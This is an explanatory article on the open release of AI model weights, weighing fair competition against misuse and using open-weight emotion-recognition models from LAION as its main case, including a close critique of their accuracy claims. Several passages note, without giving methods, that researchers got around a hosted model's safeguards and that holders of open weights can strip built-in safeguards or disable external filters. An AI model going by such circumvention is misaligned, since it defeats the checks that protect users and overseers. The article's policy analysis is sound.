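# Open release of powerful AI capabilities: fair competition and the risk of misuse

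## What does it mean to release an AI capability openly?

Releasing an AI capability openly means publishing the trained model behind it, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. A developer can instead keep the model private and, at most, let people use it over the internet. Large AI companies mostly keep their strongest systems private. Many independent programmers, academics and small firms want these systems published because they cannot afford to train their own. The capabilities include writing software, finding security flaws and emotion recognition, which means estimating a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice or text. Emotion recognition is a good first example because most people can picture one use they would welcome and another they would resent.

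Supporters of open release mainly argue that it is fairer, because when only a handful of companies hold a capability, they decide who may build on it and at what price. Opponents answer that nobody can take a published model back, and that some people who download it will use it to manipulate or harm others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes both the main benefits and the main risks to the fact that anyone can obtain, inspect and alter the model's weights.

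### Weights

A modern AI model learns from examples. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, such as a question into an answer or a recorded voice into a score for anger. The weights contain what the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* divides a model into its architecture (the layout of the calculation), its weights, and the code that runs it.

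The weights are also expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the result of that spending without repeating it. Yet the weights are ordinary computer files, which people can copy and pass on.

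People who have a model's files may still lack the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says that running it takes at least 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. A model that only scores emotion in a voice, by contrast, can be small enough to run on a laptop.

### The range of access

Developers have more choices than "open" or "closed" release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven. Five steps cover most of the range.

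| Step | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Selected partners | Use of the model under an agreement | Monitor use, end a partner's access, update the model, withdraw it | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted service | Answers from a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers | The same, for every user at once | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
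| Downloadable weights | A copy to run, study and change | Publish a newer version and hope that people adopt it | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
| Weights with data and code | A copy, plus the means to examine how the developer made it | The same as with downloadable weights | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A hosted service runs the model on computers that the developer controls or rents. Users send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore keep records, filter requests, close accounts and quickly replace the model. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights.

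The American company Anthropic had to use nearly all of these powers within three weeks in June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and offered Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public as a hosted service. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with the new filter in place for every user.

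If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have done almost none of this. But the episode also shows the risk of depending on a hosted service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people, and those customers lost it in one evening, through no fault of their own. A firm with a downloaded copy of another model would have kept working.

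Developers also lack complete control over hosted models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that providers see little of what customers do with the answers, and that customers who are allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards. But a provider that discovers a problem can still act on it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the public release of a model's weights as the critical boundary in the range of release options. After that point, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down.

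In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to go further. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, whose skill at finding and exploiting security flaws had grown faster than the company expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. It published the weights on 28 August, having already conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model after that.

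### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but "open-weight" is the accurate term for most of them. Open-source software comes with its source code and with permission for anyone to use, study, modify and share it. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) reports that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, spent two years adapting it to AI. The new definition keeps the four freedoms and requires developers to give detailed information about the training data. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also lists the training software, the weights, and all the training data that the developer may legally share.

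Few well-known models are open source in the strict sense. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and withholds the training code. BigScience, a research collaboration, published BLOOM with its data and code, which puts it at the far end of the table, but its licence restricts how people may use the model.

Releasing only a model's weights hinders independent developers and researchers more than people who want to misuse it. A developer who has only the weights can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it, and must wait for the original company to produce the next one. A researcher who wants to know why a model misreads certain faces will also want to see the faces it was trained on. Open weights therefore give people who support open release for reasons of fairness only part of what they want. Someone who plans to cause harm, however, rarely needs more than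 the weights.

Licence terms do little to control how people use openly released models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it. A licence deters only people who fear a lawsuit, and the developer has to discover a breach before it can sue.

### Why publication is irreversible

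Every download creates a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. Its owner can duplicate, alter or repost it. In early September 2026, little more than a week after publication, Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads, though one person may account for many. The page also listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which are compressed to run on smaller machines. All of these copies and versions would remain if Z.ai deleted its own files.

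Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers publish most open models, can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still look for a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Existing copies also make flaws harder to fix. The developer of a hosted model can fix it for all users, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version, and people who want to use the flaw have the least reason to install it.

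A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot undo publication. This is a reason for care before publishing, and for some models a reason to wait, although people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime. Keeping the weights private does not guarantee their security, since thieves or insiders could take them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

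### Safeguards around a model and inside it

A safeguard is any measure that hinders harmful use, and where the developer puts it matters a great deal. Some safeguards are part of the service, such as account checks, usage limits and Fable 5's classifiers. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if they find signs of a dangerous request or answer. Anthropic sets them to err on the side of caution, so they also block some harmless requests. It also keeps customer data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the classifiers.

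These safeguards are separate from the weights. They are programs and procedures that run on the developer's side of the connection, and a person who downloads the model runs it without that connection. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling external safeguards trivial. The same weakness affects the hidden marks that some services add to synthetic speech or images so that others can recognise them as synthetic.

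Developers create built-in safeguards by training the model itself, for instance to decline certain requests, so these safeguards do come with the download. But people who hold the weights can remove them by altering the model, far more easily than users of a closed model could. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite.

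A sturdier approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this resists later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The approach works best when the hazard is a small part of what a general model knows. It helps much less with emotion recognition, where the developer set out to build the very ability that worries people.

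### Dual use

A dual-use capability is one that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. An example would be a model that scores a face or voice for states such as irritation, doubt and relief. The non-profit LAION has already published emotion models with downloadable weights.

One programmer puts the model into a phone app for people who struggle to read faces. During a conversation the app tells its user that the other person seems confused, and the user stops to explain. Another programmer connects the model to the phone system of a sales team. When the doubt in a caller's voice gives way to resignation, a prompt on the salesperson's screen says to press for the sale now. That comes close to manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. (Whether such a tool would work depends on how accurate the scores are.)

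The two products can use identical weights and produce identical scores. They differ in the software around the model and whose interests it serves. A language model can sometimes infer a harmful purpose from the wording of a request, but the emotion recogniser receives only a few seconds of audio, which give a built-in safeguard no indication of why anyone wants them scored.

If the developer offered the recogniser only as a hosted service, it could forbid sales use in its terms, notice a customer who sends in thousands of recorded calls a day, and close the account. It would lose these controls if it published the weights. But published weights may be better for the phone app. It could analyse faces on the phone, without sending pictures of friends and strangers to a company's servers, and it would keep working if the company raised its prices or dropped the product.

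### Who should have it, and who should decide?

A central question in the dispute over open release is whether powerful AI capabilities should be available only to the companies that can afford to build them, to a limited group of approved users, or to anyone who wants them. The answer depends partly on how much people gain from open access and partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. CSET observes that when these quantities are uncertain, people tend to fall back on the concern they started with, whether that is innovation, security or the distribution of power in the industry.

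The other question is who should decide. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai set its own two-week delay for GLM-5.3, while the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's advanced models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in statute, and did not think the June order met that standard. Independent developers and the people whose faces and voices a recogniser would score had no formal part in any of these decisions.

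## How good is openly released emotion recognition?

In June 2025 LAION, a non-profit based in Hamburg, and the chip maker Intel published EmoNet, a collection of datasets and benchmarks (standard tests) for emotion in faces and voices. They also released the open-weight Empathic Insight models, which score a picture or a recording for 40 emotions. On LAION's own benchmarks, these models agree with human experts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading closed model from Google. But the experts agree so little with one another that this result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, and there is little evidence of how well the models work on real people.

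### Forty categories

Most earlier collections of emotional speech distinguish six to nine emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness. To make a finer list, LAION's developers scanned the 946-page *Handbook of Emotions* and had the language model GPT-4 pick out nouns that might name an emotion. They removed duplicates and, with advice from psychologists, sorted the remaining 170 or so terms into 40 groups. Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues present the list in *EmoNet-Face*. It includes familiar emotions such as anger and relief, mental states such as doubt and concentration, and bodily states such as pain, fatigue and intoxication. They concede that the list comes from Western psychology and may not fit other cultures.

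### Synthetic faces and voices

The faces come from the image generators Midjourney and Flux. One prompt asked for a realistic close-up of a 70-year-old Latina who seems to experience triumph, with a strong facial expression. The developers varied age and gender across 14 ethnic backgrounds to create 203,201 images. For the voices, they told an OpenAI audio model to perform like an actor auditioning for a film. This produced more than 4,500 hours of speech in 11 voices and four languages, as Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *EmoNet-Voice*.

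Synthetic data let the developers cover shame, pain and sexual desire without recording anyone in those states. But nobody in the synthetic pictures and recordings felt anything, so their labels can only be checked against what human observers think they see or hear. The voice models also learned from about 4,500 hours of real speech, taken from public online videos such as vlogs and diaries.

### How the experts labelled them

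Gemini labelled the full set of faces. Experts with psychology degrees also judged whether 19,999 of them showed a particular emotion. If the first expert said yes, a second judged the image, and if the second also said yes, a third did. A single no removed the image from the confirmed examples. The first two experts both said yes to only 11,018 of the images, or 55%. For the benchmark, four experts rated each of 2,500 further images for all 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7.

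For each voice clip, two from a group of six experts judged whether one named emotion was absent, weakly present or strongly present. If both heard the emotion, a third expert listened too. The launch announcement, *Do They See What We See?* by Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark of 4,692 clips and a rule that a label counts only if three experts chose exactly the same level. The results in *EmoNet-Voice* come from 12,600 clips, including many the experts disagreed on. The larger set is the fairer test, because excluding disputed clips leaves mostly easy ones.

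### From a face or a voice to forty scores

The face model first uses SigLIP2, a general-purpose image model, to turn the picture into a list of 1,152 numbers that summarise its content. Forty small networks then each use this list to score one emotion. Finally, the program can subtract each network's average score for 1,700 synthetic faces with neutral expressions, so that a neutral face scores near zero.

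The voice model first uses an adapted version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to convert up to 30 seconds of sound into about 1.15 million numbers. Again, a separate network scores each emotion. The download page for one version, LAION's *Empathic-Insight-Voice-Small*, lists further networks that estimate the speaker's age and gender and rate the voice on scales such as submissive to dominant and confident to hesitant.

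The Decoder's *LAION and Intel introduce tools ...*, a news report on the launch, includes a sample output. The model gives a close-up of a worried-looking woman high scores for disappointment, distress and anger. The distress score means that the picture resembles others that Gemini or the experts labelled as distress. It is not evidence of what caused the expression, and is only indirect evidence of what she felt. The three high scores are compatible, since a face can plausibly show several emotions at once.

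A higher score for disappointment than for anger does not reliably show that she looks more disappointed than angry. The developers trained the 40 networks separately, and subtracting the neutral average lines up their zero points but not their scales. A higher score may also reflect how clearly an emotion is present rather than how strong it is. LAION's *Empathic-Insight-Face-Large*, the download page for the face model, describes the scores as intensities that typically run from 0 to 7. But according to the appendix of *EmoNet-Face*, the developers trained the final large model on labels that recorded only whether an emotion was present.

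The voice software's example program prints the top three emotions with percentages, which compare the 40 emotions on its list with one another and do not give the probability that the speaker feels any of them. The program calculates the percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all 40 emotions. If anger scores 4, the highest value, and the other 39 emotions score 0, anger gets 58%. If all 40 emotions score 0, each gets 2.5%, and the program still prints a top three.

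It can also be hard to tell whether a voice score reflects the speaker's tone or their words. *Laion*, from heise online, describes a demonstration in which a speaker talks about going to a film festival and the captions read roughly enthusiastic, interested and optimistic. Someone reading only the transcript might guess the same. Because the model builds on a speech recogniser, it may pick up the words as well as the tone.

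### Licence, intended use and misuse

LAION published the models and datasets under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they credit the source. The code is under Apache 2.0, a similarly permissive licence. However, LAION says on the download pages that the models are for research and asks people not to use them for surveillance, emotional manipulation or critical decisions about individuals.

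The licence contains none of these limits. In the May 2025 preprint of *EmoNet-Face*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) had released the datasets "strictly as a research artifact for academic use". The final paper specifies CC BY 4.0 and includes a reminder that the law still applies, including the European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools. A company that built the voice model into a sales tool could go against LAION's wishes without breaching the licence. LAION would also struggle to find out, since the download pages do not count downloads.

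LAION published no misuse assessment. Its papers acknowledge in a few sentences that people could use the work for manipulation, and *EmoNet-Voice* calls for safeguards. They do not examine who might do so, how well it might work or how large the marginal risk is. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the face paper, asks researchers to describe their safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. Schuhmann and colleagues answered that they had filtered and reviewed the synthetic images for stereotypes and inappropriate content. This filtering and review improves the dataset but does not protect people whose faces a user later scores without their consent.

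The launch announcement mostly discusses benefits, such as assistants that notice when a pupil is confused. In it, Schuhmann and colleagues also hope the data will help future models "predict human future actions or outcomes". A manipulator would want the same ability, but the announcement does not discuss that use.

### Results against Gemini and Hume

For faces, the main measure is weighted kappa, which shows how much two raters agree beyond chance. The penalty for each image is the square of the gap between their scores, so 6 against 5 counts as 1 and 6 against 2 counts as 16. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the total expected if the same scores were paired at random. It is 1 when the raters always give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are unrelated.

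For voices, the developers used correlation, which measures how consistently the model gives higher scores to the clips that experts rate higher. It too is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

| Rater | Faces: weighted kappa with human experts | Voices: correlation with expert ratings | Voice clips without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic Insight Large | 0.180 | 0.421 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.171 | 0.416 | 0% |
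| Hume AI | 0.109 | 0.231 | 39% |
| Individual experts | 0.131 to 0.219 | – | – |

The face model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to matter in practice, although LAION claims in its announcement that the model surpasses Gemini. On a second measure for voices, which compares only the order of the ratings, Gemini scores slightly higher than the large model, 0.417 to 0.415. Gemini had no special training for the task and worked from written instructions. On faces, it rated only 1,847 of the 2,500 images before Google discontinued the version under test. The near-tie is unsurprising because the Empathic Insight models learned largely from labels that other versions of Gemini had produced.

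The lead over Hume AI, which sells emotion measurement as a hosted service, is larger but harder to interpret. Hume's voice service has its own list of emotions, and the developers could match only 29 of them to LAION's categories. The service also accepted at most five seconds of audio, while the average clip lasts ten.

Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the commercial services' missing scores to safety limits on sensitive subjects, but their detailed results don't fit that explanation well. Hume has no score for teasing or gratitude, which are hardly sensitive. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, which failed to score 28% of the clips, rated sexual lust but has no result for gratitude or hope. Mismatched categories or unreadable answers seem at least as likely to be the cause.

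All these numbers are modest. A correlation of 0.42 means that the model's scores account for about 18% of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.42 squared). The large voice model is off by an average of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Decoder mistakenly presented a correlation as a share of correct answers when it reported that LAION's face ratings match the experts "up to 40 percent of the time".

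### What "human-expert level" means

LAION says that its face model performs at the level of human experts. In a narrow sense this is true. The model's kappa of 0.18 is higher than that of three of the eight experts, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the model and the experts as a group. (Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that none exists.)

But the experts' agreement with each other is low. Pairs of experts reach an average kappa of 0.20, so their disagreements add up to 80% of what randomly pairing their ratings would produce. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate agreement. The experts score 0.19 on a related measure, for which the same paper gives 0.67 as a common threshold for acceptable agreement.

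The average combines very different scores for different emotions. On that second measure, the experts reach 0.58 for elation and 0.46 for anger, but fall slightly below zero for interest and concentration. When three annotators judged 2,000 images a second time, they repeated their own answers in 85% to 96% of cases, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. People seem to read faces fairly consistently, but differently from one another.

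A blind comparison is a better test of the model. Two people who had not labelled the images compared two anonymous lists of emotions for each of 999 images. One list combined the ratings of several experts, and the other contained the model's five strongest predictions. The judges preferred the experts' list for 71% of the images. For synthetic faces, the model can therefore stand in for a single expert, but a small panel still does clearly better.

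### From synthetic faces to real people

LAION warns on its download page that the face model may not work well on photographs of real people. The final version of *EmoNet-Face* added a test on two collections of such photographs, and reports an accuracy of 78% on the one with 152 images and 76% on the one with 31,002. The collections use only eight labels, so Schuhmann and colleagues had to assign each of their 40 emotions to one of the eight.

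There are good reasons to distrust these figures. The developers describe counting a label as present when any emotion assigned to it passes a low threshold of 3.75%, so several of the eight labels can be present at once. They report how often the model found the right label but not how often it also found wrong ones, so a program that always reported all eight labels would score 100%.

The assignments are also odd. For the smaller collection, the model's "fear" counts as surprise and its "surprise" as fear. For the larger one, infatuation counts as sadness. If the developers chose these pairings after seeing how the model behaved, the results would overstate its accuracy. Even with these pairings, the model found contempt in fewer than a third of the photographs labelled with it.

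The evidence is better for voices. In September 2026 the same group published *VoiceNet* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark of real speech. An Empathic Insight model proposed emotions for 3,944 clips, and three psychology experts judged whether each emotion was present. A majority of the experts confirmed 79% of the emotions the model had predicted. But they also heard an emotion in 35% to 38% of the cases where the model had ranked it last or second-last, or had predicted its opposite. The model clearly detects emotion to some extent, but any single prediction remains doubtful.

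The experts again disagreed a great deal. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.086 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Schuhmann and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the others, they found a balanced accuracy of 57%, against 50% for guessing. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for "present" and "absent", so that always giving the same answer earns nothing.)

VoiceNet also introduced an open model, VoiceCLAP-Large, which reaches 68% agreement with the majority verdict on clips that the developers had not used to set its thresholds. They warn that this does not show the model is better than humans, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and therefore easier to match. The scores can still be useful when agreement between individuals is low, because combining several opinions can bring out a signal that is faint in each one.

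The models recognize some emotions much better than others. For distress, impatience, anger and sadness, at least one model's scores correlate with the experts' votes at more than 0.5. For doubt, no model gets above 0.29. The imagined sales tool that waits for doubt to fade from a caller's voice would therefore depend on one of the emotions that models recognize least well. A tool that detects distress could be more accurate.

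### Do expressions reveal emotions?

Even a model that always agreed with observers would measure only how people appear to others. Psychologists have long disagreed about how closely people's appearance matches what they feel. According to basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, humans share a small set of evolved emotions, each with its own facial expression. According to the theory of constructed emotion, the brain builds emotions from bodily sensations, learned concepts and the situation, so the same emotion can look different on different occasions.

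In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett, who developed the second theory, and four other researchers reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found some connection, but it was too weak to support reading emotions from faces alone. Adults in the studies scowled only about 30% of the time when angry, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

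Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 people in a crowd of 1,000 are angry, and that 30% of them scowl (15 people), as do 5% of the other 950 (about 48 people). A camera that detected every scowl perfectly and treated scowling as a sign of anger would miss 35 of the 50 angry people, and fewer than one in four of the people it flagged would be angry.

Alan Cowen and three colleagues replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions*. They argued that the review mainly tested six stereotyped faces, which are a poor sample of human expression. In their view, people convey dozens of emotions through blends of face, voice and posture, so the failure of those six faces is weak evidence about other expressions. Cowen later founded Hume AI, which gave him a commercial interest in the answer.

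In 2021 Cowen and other colleagues analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 facial expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but it does not show what the people in the videos felt, because the researchers had no reports of their feelings.

EmoNet addresses part of Cowen's criticism, since it has 40 categories and allows several at once. It cannot address Barrett's, because a synthetic face has no feeling behind it to compare with the score. Its developers, Schuhmann and colleagues, largely accept her view. They write that observers use context to interpret emotions rather than simply reading them off the face, and they suggest estimating several plausible emotions instead of seeking one correct label.

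Both camps accept that expressions carry some information and that context adds more. They disagree mainly about how much a richer description of face, voice and body can reveal. How accurate emotion recognition needs to be depends on the task. A company that makes thousands of calls might profit from a signal only slightly better than chance, but a doctor deciding about one patient would need a much more reliable one.

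### Language models on emotional-intelligence tests

Language models are much better at understanding emotional situations than at recognising expressions. In 2025 Katja Schlegel of the University of Bern and two colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The questions describe a situation in words and ask, for example, what a person probably feels or how someone could best handle a conflict. The models chose the right answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies of the same tests.

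DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was one of the six and also beat the human average, so this ability was already available for download in 2025. The researchers also had ChatGPT write new questions for each test, and people found the new versions about as difficult as the originals. That makes it less likely that the models had just memorised published answers.

The tests measure knowledge about emotions described in text, and no model had to look at a face, listen to a voice or deal with a real person who was upset. But a developer could connect an emotion recogniser to a language model, so that the recogniser detects signs of distress and the language model chooses a response. The combined product would inherit the recogniser's errors, although the language model could use the conversation to correct some of them.

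### The gap between open and closed voice models

On LAION's 2025 benchmark, almost no gap remained between the best open and closed models on one task, rating emotions in short synthetic clips. It is unclear whether the gap has since widened. VoiceNet, LAION's 2026 benchmark, compares eleven models that match recordings with written descriptions, but includes no closed commercial services. The models it compares varied widely in how well they ranked clips by emotion. Seven general audio models did little better than chance, while LAION's two specialised models came first and second.

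If closed models have an advantage, it may be in live conversation, where a system has to follow what people say, notice a change of tone and reply in a suitable voice. Schuhmann and colleagues explicitly exclude spoken dialogue from their benchmark, and a good result on separate clips is weak evidence of conversational skill. A small group of open developers may also find that skill harder to match than a set of emotion scores.

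The 2025 models were also built using closed ones. OpenAI's model generated the synthetic voices, and the voice models were trained on scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The open models' scores correlated better with those of human experts than Gemini 2.0 Flash's did (about 0.42 against 0.35). Open developers can therefore catch up quickly on a narrow ability if they can use a closed service to produce training data, but they depend on its owner to keep allowing this.

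By 2026 this dependence had weakened. Schuhmann and colleagues used an open-source model, MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking, to describe 8.6 million voice clips in detail for training. They also used their own Empathic Insight model to add emotion scores to 71.8 million clips, about 215,600 hours of speech, and published the scores for others to use.

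## Is it unfair if only large laboratories have these capabilities?

LAION published its emotion models partly because its members do not want only a few companies to own such technology. Christoph Schuhmann, a teacher who helped found LAION and now chairs it, reached this view in 2021, when OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E but did not release the model. He later told a reporter, according to Gulf News, that centralising the technology in one, two or three companies would have "really bad effects for society". When EmoNet launched in June 2025, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that they wanted to "truly democratize this field", and promised to score millions of voice recordings for anyone to use.

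LAION gives its reasons more fully in a profile for Falling Walls, a science foundation. It says few academics can afford to train a large model, so most cannot study such models or check what the companies say about them. LAION also objects to the concentration of power and wants AI to become "a common resource accessible to all".

The word "democratize" combines three claims: that developers should be able to compete with the large laboratories, that users should not depend on a few suppliers, and that nobody should hold concentrated power over other people. An open release can advance the first two without the third. If a small software firm uses LAION's voice model to build the sales tool that detects fading doubt, competition increases and the firm depends on no supplier. But the people who answer the firm's calls gain nothing, and one more company can score their voices.

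### Developers should be able to compete

Even a newcomer with a good idea for a product would never start if it first had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model. With published weights, it can build on an existing model and spend its money on the product.

Open models can also benefit people who never use them, because a supplier has to charge less once its customers can credibly leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price for hosted use. According to industry reports, DeepSeek has set the level of hosted prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who stayed with other suppliers.

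Open weights give newcomers only part of what they lack. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open models mostly put pressure on the price of the model itself. Large companies still have their private data, distribution and existing customers. For example, a start-up with an emotion recogniser as good as Google's would still lack Google's phones to distribute it on.

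Running a model also costs money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace a supplier's fees with the cost of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, renting a machine that can run a model with 70 billion weights costs about $15,000 a month. Suppose a hosted service charged $1 per million tokens, a hypothetical price. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A firm would have to process 15 billion tokens a month before renting the machine became cheaper, even without counting engineers' pay. An emotion recogniser that fits on a laptop avoids most of this expense.

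People who say that the large laboratories "already have" a capability tend to overlook whether they use or sell it. A laboratory that does neither gains no advantage over small rivals in that market. In emotion recognition, small developers did face such competition, from Hume AI and Google's Gemini. But they could already rent the technology from both, and LAION's release mainly gave them their own copy to run and change.

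### Users should not depend on a few suppliers

The supplier of a hosted service can raise prices, replace the model or withdraw it, and customers have to accept the change, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026 when Fable 5 became unavailable. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies must automate their work but "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". It also rightly points out that customers who run a model on their own machines don't have to rely on a supplier's promise not to look at their data. LAION lists "fully local, sovereign model deployment" among its interests, and the case for it is strong when the data includes recordings of people's faces and voices.

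Most firms will not want to run their own machines. They can still avoid depending on a single supplier, because several companies offer the same open model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured this market in late 2025 and found that the hosts' listed prices were fairly similar, while speed, error handling and the length of text they accepted varied a good deal. A firm can therefore change hosts and keep its model, although it should test the new service first.

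However, the customer's copy of a published model will fall behind unless somebody keeps publishing better ones. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that perhaps only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier open models, and that they may do so only for a time. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese open models with the House's select committee on China, says leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support. Some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

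### Power over people should not be concentrated

If only one company could reliably read the moods of hundreds of millions of people, it might learn when each of them was most likely to buy, give in or believe something. Outsiders would have no way to find out how well this worked, which would make the company's power harder to resist. If the model were public, researchers could study it, journalists could demonstrate it and other developers could look for defences. LAION makes a similar argument in its profile for Falling Walls, saying that greater transparency helps to prevent biased systems and leads to better-informed public debate.

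The argument works only if publication gives some power to the people whose faces and voices the model scores, and it is hard to see how it would give them much. An emotion recogniser is useful to someone who has recordings, a stream of customers and something to sell. A company with a million recorded calls can do far more with the model than a person who receives one of those calls. That person could run the same model on the salesperson's voice, but learning the salesperson's apparent mood would give them little protection.

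Research access is more valuable. LAION published so much that outsiders can test its models on real people and question its methods. But studying LAION's model reveals little about the private model of a company that publishes nothing, and it is that company's power that is in question. To limit that power, lawmakers would have to require inspections of the company or restrict how it uses the scores.

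Of the three claims, the dependence claim gives the best reason to publish emotion-recognition weights. The competition claim gives a moderately good reason, and the power claim gives the weakest, although it has the most moral force.

### How widely firms build on open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Their cumulative downloads grew sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and by March 2026 had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. By February 2026, 70% of newly published adaptations were built on Chinese models.

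Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated tests can download the same small model thousands of times, while a large company may download a model once and run it for years. Lambert and Brand also want more investment in open models, so they have a reason to draw attention to them. But their other data point the same way, and so do later figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that went through OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026. (OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may not be typical.)

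In the congressional investigation, the two committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies of all sizes increasingly adopt Chinese open models because these are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the committees' findings, Airbnb's assistant uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen, runs on the computers of a US-based provider, and handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

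Airbnb's chief executive had explained the choice by calling Qwen "fast and cheap", a remark that the House Homeland Security Committee quoted in an April letter to him. The savings can be large. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* repeats one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. This is one person's figure, but with a gap of twenty to one, DeepSeek would still be much cheaper even if the estimate were well off.

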